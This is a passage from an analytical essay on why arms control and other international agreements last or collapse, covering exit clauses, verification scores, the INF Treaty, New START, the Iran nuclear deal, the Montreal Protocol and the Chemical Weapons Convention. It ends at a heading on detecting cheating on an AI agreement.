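For example, a rising state might expect benefits worth 3 a year outside a treaty for the next five years and 5 a year after that, and value each year at nine-tenths of the year before. If it can leave freely, it gains by joining for anything above 3, because it can leave once it is stronger. If it can never leave, it needs at least 3 + 2 × 0.9⁵, or about 4.2, every year. The other side can offer that much for a permanent treaty, or offer less now and expect a demand for new terms in five years.

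But declining states may use the exit more than rising ones. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas collected 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022 and found that states in decline were more likely to leave. They explain that a declining state has its best chance to bargain now, while a rising state can expect better terms if it waits. A rising state can still insist on an exit when it signs and then keep it in reserve. The finding may not apply to arms treaties, because a state that leaves an organisation often wants to change its rules and come back, whereas a state that leaves an arms treaty may simply want the weapons.

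### North Korea's one day of notice

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bans most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Under Article X, a party may withdraw because of extraordinary events, but it must give three months' notice and send its reasons to the other parties and the UN Security Council.

North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. International inspectors had found signs that it had made more plutonium than it declared, and they wanted to visit two more sites. North Korea blamed American military exercises and accused the inspectors of bias. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. On 10 January 2003 it ended the suspension and announced that it would be out of the treaty the next day, since it had served all but one day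 of its notice.

Article X has no provision for pausing a notice, so many governments thought North Korea had to start again with a new three-month notice and new reasons. Even then, it could have left by April 2003. The members have never agreed on North Korea's status, and at their meetings the chair has avoided the question by keeping its nameplate out of sight. After North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, the Security Council demanded in Resolution 1718 that it retract its withdrawal, but it did not.

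Later evidence indicates that North Korea had been secretly buying uranium-enrichment equipment while still a member. Leaving does not excuse earlier violations, as Helfer points out, but it does end the duty to admit inspectors under the treaty. The exit clause was therefore useful to a government that had cheated and was close to being caught. A longer notice period would have given other governments more time to respond, but only if North Korea had respected it.

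### Leaving the mine-ban treaty

The 1997 mine-ban treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. A member can leave on six months' notice if it explains its reasons in full. If it is fighting a war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over.

On 27 June 2025, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, which no country had left before. Finland followed on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, and all five were out by late February 2026. Their governments said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made their region much more dangerous. Russia had never joined the treaty and was using mines heavily in Ukraine.

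Norway also borders Russia and had the same right to leave the mine-ban treaty, but chose to stay. Ukraine wanted to leave but could not lawfully withdraw during a war, so in July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending its obligations instead. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several members objected.

The wartime rule led the five countries to leave before they needed the mines, because they could not have left once a war had begun. Without the rule, they might have waited, but members could also have dropped the ban just when it was supposed to restrain them.

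### What an exit costs

Withdrawal seems to damage a state's relations with the remaining members. In the working paper *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt (2023) compared how often states joined treaties with a country before and after it left one. The data cover 2,579 multilateral treaties and 222 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which a state was the first to leave on its own. Schmidt matched each remaining member with states outside the treaty that had similar trade and past cooperation with the departing state. Over the seven years after an exit, the remaining members joined 7.9 percent fewer treaties with the country that left than these outsiders did. For an average treaty with 25 members, this means about 29 fewer ratifications out of an expected 368.

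The outsiders' behaviour didn't change, although they should have become more cautious too if withdrawal gave a country a general reputation for unreliability. Schmidt's explanation is that governments react mainly to broken commitments they have experienced themselves. The decline didn't begin before the exits, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that relations were already souring.

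A loss of 8 percent could discourage a government with a minor complaint, but is unlikely to discourage one that thinks its survival is at stake. Only nine of the 222 exits in the study were from security treaties, so the loss from leaving an arms agreement is especially uncertain. The study also leaves out bilateral treaties such as the ABM Treaty.

An organisation usually survives a withdrawal, as the earlier study of 532 organisations showed. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas estimated that when a founding member leaves, the risk that the organisation ceases to exist in the following year rises about fivefold, allowing for its size, region and purpose. The margin of error is wide, from about 1.4 to 20 times. Some of these exits were probably symptoms of decline. The United States and Brazil, for example, left the International Tin Council in 1982, when falling demand was already undermining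 its efforts to support the price of tin.

Departures by several members at once had no clear effect on an organization's survival. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, an earlier draft by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, reported that the risk of an organization's death tripled when a third of its members left, but the published estimates are too imprecise to support this.

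### Do the clauses cause the collapse?

Exit clauses alone don't cause treaties to collapse, because states rarely withdraw. Schmidt's records contain 74,255 ratifications and 1,430 withdrawals, or about one withdrawal for every 52 ratifications. Norway had the same right to withdraw as Finland but didn't use it. The lack of a lawful exit also doesn't keep a determined government in, as Indonesia and Ukraine showed. In the North Korean and mine-ban cases, states left for reasons outside the treaty, and the clause mostly affected when they left and what they were required to say.

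The clauses can still do harm. Leaving lawfully has milder consequences than breaching an agreement, and the difference could matter to an undecided government. Daßler and colleagues think that the European Union's exit clause probably made it easier for Britain to leave, and that such clauses may make exits more likely in the long run. Researchers can't easily measure this effect, because negotiators may include an exit clause when they already expect trouble. Some treaties would also have had fewer members, or none, without an exit clause.

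Expiry clauses are more plausibly a cause of collapse than withdrawal clauses are. To end a treaty of unlimited duration, a government has to decide to leave, defend the decision and take the blame. When a treaty has an end date, a government that is distracted or mildly dissatisfied can let it lapse by doing nothing. New START allowed only one extension, of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. It expired in 2026 without either country having given notice of withdrawal. Relations were bad enough that one of them might have left anyway, but without an end date it would have had to give notice.

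## Inspected arms agreements that ended anyway

New START had some of the strictest inspection rules of any arms agreement, but it still ended. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored the verification rules of 31 arms agreements from 0 to 100, using a database at Uppsala University. Of the four highest-scoring agreements, only START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, ran its full term and had a successor.

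| Agreement | Score | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | Expired on schedule in 2009; New START replaced it |
| New START | 56.84 | Russia suspended it in 2023; expired in 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | The United States left in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 | The United States left in 2018; UN sanctions returned in 2025 |
| Open Skies, on observation flights | 36.47 | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
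| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | Still in force |

### What the scores measure

The score combines six features of an agreement: how many verification methods it has, how much inspectors may see, whether they are independent of the parties, whether a party can delay or refuse an inspection, what the agreement provides about satellites and other national technical means, and how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover.

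Wan and colleagues chose the weights themselves. They gave 2.0 each to the number of methods and the depth of access, 1.5 each to automatic inspections and the stages covered, and less to the other two features. The four favoured features together carry more than 70 percent of the total weight, compared with 67 percent if all six counted equally. An online tool lets users change the weights and see how the ranking changes. Giving more weight to independent inspectors would probably move the Iran deal up, because it relied on an international agency while the three treaties above it relied on the parties' own inspectors. But no sensible weights would close the gap of about 40 points between START I and the Biological Weapons Convention.

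Some individual scores look odd. The Antarctic Treaty gets only 17.35, although its main members may inspect any station on the continent at any time. The scores also rate only the written rules, so the INF Treaty gets 53.74 even though its inspections stopped in 2001, eighteen years before the treaty ended.

Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to "political symmetry", meaning that Washington and Moscow were equally keen and equally able to demand strict checks from each other. Treaties between two parties therefore tend to score well, but unlike the Biological Weapons Convention they end as soon as one party leaves, so their collapse doesn't show that inspections shorten an agreement's life.

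### The INF Treaty

The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors counted the missiles at declared bases, watched their destruction, returned at short notice to check that the sites stayed empty, and kept a permanent watch outside one missile plant in each country. The inspection rights lasted 13 years, until 31 May 2001. After that, each side could monitor the other only with its own satellites and sensors.

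American officials date the first tests of a new Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, to about 2008. The treaty did not cover missiles fired from ships, and it let countries test them from fixed launchers on land. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said Russia had used this exception by first firing the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then firing it a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each test could pass as lawful, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range.

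Longer inspections might not have caught the new missile, because inspectors could visit only sites that the two governments had declared. Most of those sites were connected to the old missiles, and a different company designed the new one.

The American response was slow:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Washington raises the tests privately with Moscow |
| July 2014 | It publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
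| Early 2017 | Officials report that Russia has deployed the missile |
| December 2017 | Washington restricts trade with two Russian companies |
| February 2019 | It gives six months' notice of withdrawal |
| 2 August 2019 | The treaty ends |

In the earlier missile example, keeping the deal is worth 30 in total, and cheating is worth more than that only if the rival takes longer than about six and a half years to respond. Cheating is worth about 26 if the response comes after five years, roughly when Washington complained in private, and about 37 if it comes after eleven, when the treaty ended. In this example, a prompt response to the discovery would have made cheating worth less than keeping the deal, even though discovery took five years.

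Russia probably gained from cheating later than in the example, because it had no missiles in the field until about 2016. Washington also had reasons to wait. It had no comparable missile ready, its European allies did not want new ones on their soil, and the Obama administration hoped to bring Russia back into compliance. Russia denied breaking the treaty and said the 9M729 could fly only 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of a violation, saying that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles.

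Russia's payoff without the treaty, N, had changed more than any other term in its compliance condition. Since the mid-2000s its leaders had complained that countries near Russia, including China, Iran and Pakistan, could build missiles that Russia had given up. Perkovich argues in *No Losers* that a state will become interested in cheating or withdrawing if the military balance moves against it after it signs, and that Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way. Cheating suited Russia better than leaving as long as the United States complied. Perkovich adds that a government without rival parties or free media may find cheating less risky.

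The American payoffs changed for two reasons. Once Russia had deployed the missile, the United States was restraining itself alone, so the treaty was worth less to it. China, which had never joined, had also built a large force of the banned types. In 2017 the head of the US Pacific Command told Congress that about 95 percent of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China were a member. China's buildup raised the American N, because leaving the treaty would let the United States deploy similar missiles in Asia.

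It is hard to say whether Russia's violation or concern about China mattered more in the US withdrawal from the INF Treaty. President Trump cited both countries when he announced it, and the violation gave him a good legal case for a step that some officials wanted mainly because of China. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles first, but in August 2025 said it no longer felt bound by that promise.

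### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and the two countries exchanged data and notified each other when they moved weapons. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, and in January 2023 the United States formally found Russia in breach.

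The following month, President Putin announced on television that Russia was suspending the treaty, so no satellite was needed to detect the breach. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, he said Russia would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and if France and Britain took part in arms talks. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded in kind.

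The suspension ended each country's monitoring inside the other, but both said they would keep to the limits. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* describes the suspension as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine. On this reading, Russia had a goal outside the treaty and gave up the part of the treaty it could most easily do without. The value of p in the compliance condition fell, while the gain from exceeding the limits stayed small.

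Even with p lower, later State Department reports quoted by the Federation of American Scientists found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of 2024. American analysts could therefore still monitor Russia fairly closely without inspectors. But they could not be sure about a small excess, the kind of question inspectors used to settle by counting warheads on site.

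By the time the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the American government no longer wanted it. NIPP (2026), from the National Institute for Public Policy, argues that an extension would have bound only the United States, since Russia had stopped implementing the treaty, and that the country could soon face two nuclear equals instead of one. The first point is overstated, because Russia had kept fairly close to the limits, but the second is harder to answer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative cites Pentagon estimates that China's stockpile has nearly tripled since 2020, to just over 600 warheads, and will reach 1,000 by 2030. A limit designed for a single rival is worth less to a government that wants to deter two, so C had fallen for Washington, much as it had in the INF case.

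Washington also had an older complaint about Russia's lead in short-range nuclear weapons, which New START had never covered. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, called this lead an "intolerable disadvantage".

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for a year after it expired, without verification. Trump said the idea sounded good but never formally replied. Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. The United States has made no such promise. *State Department Official*, an Antiwar.com article, reports that the State Department denied having even a "gentlemen's agreement" with Moscow.

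Neither country has announced an increase. In July 2026 Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, acknowledged that the United States was not talking about adding warheads. But he complained that it had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on missiles and to convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons again (Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*). Congress had already provided $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the navy had closed to comply with the treaty.

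Both countries could expand fairly quickly. The estimates below come from the Federation of American Scientists.

| Extra warheads | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | About 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500 | 200–300 |
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds |

The bombers would take days or weeks to load and the submarines many months. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that Russia could quickly pull ahead if Washington started such a race. This may be one reason the limits have lasted longer than the treaty. Another is that both countries had planned their new forces around those limits, so keeping to them for a while requires little change.

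*The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) proposes a simple political pledge by the United States, Russia and China to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. When Washington and Moscow last exchanged figures, in September 2022, the United States had 659 and Russia had 540. Lewis puts China at about 492. None of them would have to cut anything, and they could count each other's missiles and bombers by satellite. The pledge would leave warheads unlimited, as Lewis admits, and would hold only while all three preferred it to building more.

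The presidents of the three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no grounds for saying that formal talks would begin, with the United States alone or with China as well (Kommersant, *Рябков*, 2026). Putin's original offer covers only the year to 5 February 2027.

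### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran promised to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and to enrich it to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent suitable for a bomb. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions. The limits were meant to lengthen the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year, so that others could react.

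Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had daily access to the enrichment plants and monitored the production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. They repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. In 2016 Iran twice slightly exceeded its allowance of heavy water, a material used in some reactors, and shipped the excess abroad. The Trump administration itself told Congress in April and July 2017 that Iran was complying.

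The United States left the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Trump objected to the deal's terms, which did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups and let the main limits expire after ten to fifteen years. In the compliance condition, p was high and Iran was not cheating. But the American government judged N to be higher than C because it thought pressure without a deal was worth more than the deal.

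That judgement looks poor in hindsight. Perkovich writes that Iran came much closer to being able to make nuclear weapons than it would have under the deal. Critics can fairly reply that the deal's limits would have started to expire by now anyway, but that was a reason to negotiate an extension before 2025, not for the United States to leave in 2018.

Iran stayed within the limits for another year while European governments tried to make up for the lost trade. They largely failed, because companies did not want to lose access to the American market. Staying had become worth little more to Iran than leaving, and it began to break the terms one at a time:

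- In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on the amount of uranium and the level of enrichment.
- In November 2019 it resumed enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain.
- In January 2021 it began enriching to 20 percent.
- In February 2021 it withdrew the extra inspection rights it had granted under the deal.
- In April 2021 it began enriching to 60 percent.

Iran exceeded the nuclear deal's limits mostly in the open. It argued that the deal let a party stop meeting its obligations if others failed to meet theirs, and said it would reverse its steps if sanctions relief returned. The early steps were therefore closer to bargaining than to cheating. Enriching uranium to 60 percent was harder to reverse because Iran's scientists would keep the knowledge they gained.

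The UN Security Council resolution behind the deal contained an unusual penalty called snapback. If a party complained of serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the return of sanctions on Iran. The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but most Council members said it had given up the right by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the provision expired, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise them.

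By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, in June 2025. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency's last estimate, for the day the bombing began, was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, and the agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is. The estimated amount would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

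Iran had also told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Another war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear facilities. The only inspections in the latest quarter were at the Bushehr power plant, which the bombing had not damaged (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

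Iran still owes the agency access under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Western governments accuse Iran of "stonewalling". Iran may be hiding something, but after two bombing campaigns it also has reason to fear that whatever inspectors learn will help its attackers plan a third.

### Why detection wasn't enough

American intelligence found the 9M729 missile, Russia announced its own suspension of New START, and inspectors measured Iran's excess uranium within days. In each case the other parties knew about the breach but could not repair the agreement.

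These agreements often had no agreed response to a violation. The INF Treaty and New START each set up a commission to hear complaints, but neither commission could decide anything without the accused party's consent. The injured party could protest, copy the breach or leave. American protests did not stop Russia's 9M729 missile program. When Russia stopped sharing data in breach of New START, the United States withheld its own data, which was proportionate but left both sides knowing less. Leaving a two-party treaty ends it, so a government that still values the limits will hesitate, and the violator can benefit from the delay.

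Parties can narrow this gap by agreeing on the penalty in advance. Finke describes proposals for AI agreements in which states jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so any of them could halt a violator's work by withholding its own key. Other proposals rely on the usual sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, where some likely violators have a veto.

Snapback avoided the veto and worked as its drafters intended, but it did not bring Iran back into compliance. American sanctions had already taken away most of what Iran stood to gain from the deal, so Iran had little left to lose from the UN sanctions. The penalty also applied only to Iran, so when the United States broke its commitments, Iran's only remedy was to stop complying too.

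A better penalty would not have helped much with a party that no longer wanted the agreement. Washington left the Iran deal while inspectors were confirming that Iran was complying, and let New START lapse although Russia was offering to keep the treaty's limits. Inspectors can reassure a government that its rival is complying, but they can't resolve the government's objections to the terms. Perkovich blames American domestic politics, in which compromising with an adversary hurts leaders more than it helps them. The Iran deal was especially vulnerable because it was a political commitment that the Senate had never approved, so a new president could end American participation with an announcement.

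## What agreements that lasted show about the failures

A list of failed agreements can't show why they failed, because agreements that lasted may have the same features. Suppose 10 of 110 treaties collapsed, and 7 of those 10 had withdrawal clauses. If 70 of the 100 surviving treaties had one too, then treaties collapsed at the same rate, about 9 percent, with or without the clause, and there would be no reason to blame the clauses. Most real treaties have such a clause, so most failed treaties would have one even if the clauses did no harm.

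The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987), the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) have kept their major members for decades. Comparing them with the agreements that collapsed helps narrow down why those failed, though it can't settle the question.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in spray cans and refrigerators, destroy the high-altitude ozone that protects people from skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol at first required a 50 percent cut in CFCs by 1998, and its members later tightened it several times. Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals fell by more than 95 percent.

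The United States pushed hardest for the treaty, and it expected to gain even if nobody else took part. Sunstein cites these estimates from the US Environmental Protection Agency, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US |
|---|---|---|
| The US cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 |
| All parties cut | 3,575 | 21 |

If the benefits of different countries' cuts add up, the United States would have saved 21 billion dollars by making no cuts while other countries made theirs, but lost 1,373 billion dollars in benefits. It therefore never faced a prisoner's dilemma, because making cuts was in its interest whatever other countries did. The estimates run to 2165 and are rough, and Sunstein concedes that the agency may have wanted the agreement to look good. But the estimated benefits would have to be 65 times too high to change the conclusion.

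Smaller countries had more reason to free ride, because a country with fewer people benefits less from its own cuts. The United States had about 240 million people. By the same ratio, a country with fewer than about 4 million would have lost by acting alone, and a poor country that could spend less on health would have needed a larger population to break even. Some large countries also hesitated, including Britain, which was worried about the chemical company ICI.

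Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives the Montreal Protocol's design much of the credit for bringing countries in. Members may not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members. Developing countries accepted the same final limits as rich ones but got more time to meet them, and rich members pay developing countries' compliance costs through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007.

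The members never had to impose the trade ban, because the threat was enough. Barrett argues that outsiders believed the threat because the ban would have benefited the members by keeping CFC production from moving abroad. The threat also grew as more countries joined. For example, a country that would gain 2 by staying out but lose 0.05 in trade for each member will stay out of a treaty with 20 members and join one with more than 40. In Barrett's climate model, which has no trade penalty, a larger coalition makes leaving more attractive.

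Industry resisted less than it might have, because the companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make the replacements. American producers began to change their position in 1986, after progress on substitutes.

This makes it hard to say how much the treaty itself achieved. In the years after scientists first warned of the danger in 1974, American consumers more than halved their demand for aerosol sprays without any treaty. Some economists have argued that the Protocol only wrote down what countries would have done anyway. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) compared CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the Protocol did more than that. Even if this is right, ozone was a fairly easy problem. Barrett calls the starting conditions "unusually favourable", so the same tools might not hold a more expensive agreement together.

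### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons, and has 193 members. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit declared sites, and any member that suspects another of a violation can request a "challenge inspection". The inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification, and the suspected state can't refuse it (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

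No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, although OPCW (2025) notes that review conferences in 2003 and 2008 told the staff to stay ready to carry one out. The lack of requests is hard to interpret because the power might deter cheating so well that nobody needs to use it, or governments might be reluctant to use it.

Syria's record counts against the first explanation. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors verified the destruction of its declared stockpile by the following year. Koblentz (2026) recounts in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that President Bashar al-Assad went on using chemical weapons. After an attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, the United States and its allies launched airstrikes. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues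 that they should have asked for an inspection instead. But governments had other tools, including the OPCW's fact-finding missions.

OPCW investigators proved that Syria had used the weapons, and in 2021 the members suspended its voting rights. But only Assad's overthrow in December 2024 changed Syria's behaviour, and the members restored its vote in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The new government has let inspectors visit 20 locations, and OPCW (2026) says that Syria may have had a duty to declare at least two of them. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs that Assad's government had never declared. They had confirmed the end of the declared stockpile about twelve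 years earlier.

The treaty probably survived because Syria's violations gave other members little reason to want chemical weapons themselves. In a treaty between two rivals, a violation by one removes the other's whole benefit of staying, but here the other members still had almost everything they had joined for.

The Biological Weapons Convention has nearly as many members as the Chemical Weapons Convention but no inspections. Both treaties have had a member that cheated, and both are still in force, so inspections don't explain why they lasted. Inspections may have helped governments prove the Syrian violation sooner than the Soviet one. But Syria used its weapons and left victims as evidence, while the Soviet programme mostly stayed in laboratories. Inspectors found Syria's hidden bombs only after the government fell.

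The Chemical Weapons Convention also has current problems. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, calls it one of the most successful disarmament treaties but notes concerns about Russia's compliance. In November 2026 Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's executive council, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Koblentz reports that the United States has stopped funding work to find and destroy chemical weapons.

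### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has an exit clause much like the ABM Treaty's, but with half the notice period. Of the roughly 190 states that joined, only North Korea has tried to leave. This is partly because some of the states most likely to leave were never members. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never signed.

A country without nuclear weapons would also lose a good deal by leaving the treaty. Members get help with civilian nuclear energy, and a country that leaves invites the suspicion that it is building a bomb, which could bring sanctions or an attack. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers have little reason to leave either, since it lets them keep their weapons while limiting how many other countries get them. The Soviet Union's collapse greatly shifted the balance of power, but it didn't make any of the five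 want more nuclear-armed states.

Monitoring has worked less well. Wasil and colleagues describe how an Iranian exile group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors confirmed it only afterwards, and UN sanctions followed.

Iran may become the second country to leave the NPT. The United States and Israel bombed nuclear sites that were under international inspection, so membership evidently did not protect Iran. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate over nuclear policy. On 23 November, the Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported that Iran had drafted several withdrawal bills and was waiting for its leaders to decide.

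The members also failed to agree on a final statement at their review conference in May 2026, as they had in 2015 and 2022. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which Iran refused to accept. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The treaty's obligations don't depend on final statements, though he may prove right.

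### Failures and survivors side by side

The last three agreements in the table survived. The third column shows whether a change in relative strength made the terms less attractive to a major party. The last column leaves out the other parties' restraint, which any party that leaves puts at risk.

| Agreement | Monitoring | Harmful power shift? | Notice to leave | Key actors inside | What else a leaver loses |
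|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval limits | Good for large ships | Partly | Two years | All | Nothing |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Very weak | No | Three months | Nearly all | Little |
| ABM Treaty | Good | Yes | Six months | Both | Nothing |
| INF Treaty | Strong until 2001 | Yes | Six months | Not China | Nothing |
| Kyoto Protocol | Good | Partly | One year | Not the US; no target for China | Carbon trading rights |
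| New START | Strong until 2020 | Yes | Three months | Not China | Nothing |
| Iran nuclear deal | Very strong | No | None | All | Iran: sanctions relief. US: little |
| Paris Agreement | Reviewed self-reports | No | One year | Not the US | Little |
| Montreal Protocol | Self-reports | No | One year | Nearly all | Trade in controlled chemicals; funding for poorer members |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Strong, with gaps | No | 90 days | Nearly all | Trade in some chemicals |
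| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Strong, with gaps | No | Three months | Most | Civilian nuclear help; sanctions likely |

Ease of exit does not distinguish the agreements that lasted from those that collapsed. Two that lasted are among the easiest treaties to leave, while the Washington treaty, which collapsed, required the longest notice. Monitoring does not distinguish them either, since inspectors watched Iran more closely than anyone watches members of the Montreal Protocol. Good monitoring may still be necessary for some agreements, but it was not enough to save the ones that collapsed.

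A harmful power shift appears in five of the eight failures and in none of the agreements that lasted. However, this column depends on hindsight, because it is easier to call a shift harmful when you already know the treaty ended. The share of key actors included is only loosely related to whether an agreement lasted, since the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal both failed despite including everyone they needed at the start.

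The three agreements that lasted differ most clearly from the failures in what a member loses by leaving. In all three, a member that leaves loses something even if the others keep restraining themselves. This fits the compliance condition, in which such a loss lowers N for a member considering leaving.

Barrett gives an example that is in some ways better evidence than the table, because it involves one country under one agreement. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The United States kept them until the European Union prepared its own tariffs on products such as Florida citrus fruit, less than a year before a presidential election in which Florida mattered. President Bush then lifted the steel tariffs, and the United States never considered leaving the organisation. Bush may have had other reasons too, but the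 timing suggests the threat worked.

The table still can't prove that exit costs keep agreements alive. Its five yes-or-no features allow 32 combinations, but it covers only eleven agreements. The survivors also share features the table omits. All three have around 190 members or more, so one party's departure would not end them the way it ended the ABM and INF treaties. Most of their members gave up something they did not badly want. A country with no plans for chemical weapons would probably stay in the Chemical Weapons Convention even without exit costs.

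### What larger counts can settle

Larger samples avoid some of these problems. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, less than one a year, which supports the claim that states usually compete without such agreements. But Vaynman defines arms control broadly, including demilitarised zones and terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. A defeated country may comply for very different reasons from a willing partner.

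*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) ranks 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their oversight. The highest category allows an independent body to verify compliance, the next relies on self-reports, and the third only lets parties raise concerns. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements have no oversight. A heading in the article describes this as 40 percent of all regulated weapons, but the figure refers to agreements, and one agreement can cover several weapons.

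They also found 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, which they attribute to a loss of trust between rivals. That is plausible, but the end of the Cold War had also created an unusual number of opportunities for agreement. Some of the resulting treaties still operate, so the fall in new agreements does not necessarily mean that fewer are in force.

Wan and colleagues call agreements without oversight fragile. Their count can't show this because it covers the agreements' terms, not how long they lasted. Even a count of lifespans could mislead. In Vaynman's account, states that already trust each other are content with light monitoring or none, while suspicious rivals sign only if they can watch each other closely. Monitored agreements may therefore collapse more often because the states that sign them trust each other less, not because monitoring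 makes them fail.

An invented example shows how much this can distort the results. Suppose states could make 100 deals, 50 easy and 50 hard. They sign all the easy ones without inspections, and all of them last. Inspections allow them to sign 25 of the hard ones, and 15 of those last, so inspections produce 15 lasting agreements that would not otherwise exist. But a researcher would find that every uninspected agreement survived and only 60 percent of the inspected ones did, and might conclude that inspections do harm. The researcher would also miss the 25 hard deals that nobody signed.

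Missing cases may help explain why, as Barrett (2000) observed, scholars could not agree on whether free riding and compliance were real problems for treaties. If Fearon is right that governments avoid deals they can't enforce, both problems will look smaller in signed treaties than they are.

Counting agreements can show how common a feature is and can disprove a claim that the feature always leads to collapse. To estimate a feature's effect, researchers need to compare cases that differ in little else. Including failed negotiations, such as the 1964 talks on freezing missile forces, accounts for some of the agreements that were never reached, but it leaves out deals that no government thought worth proposing.

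## Whether cheating on an AI agreement could be detected

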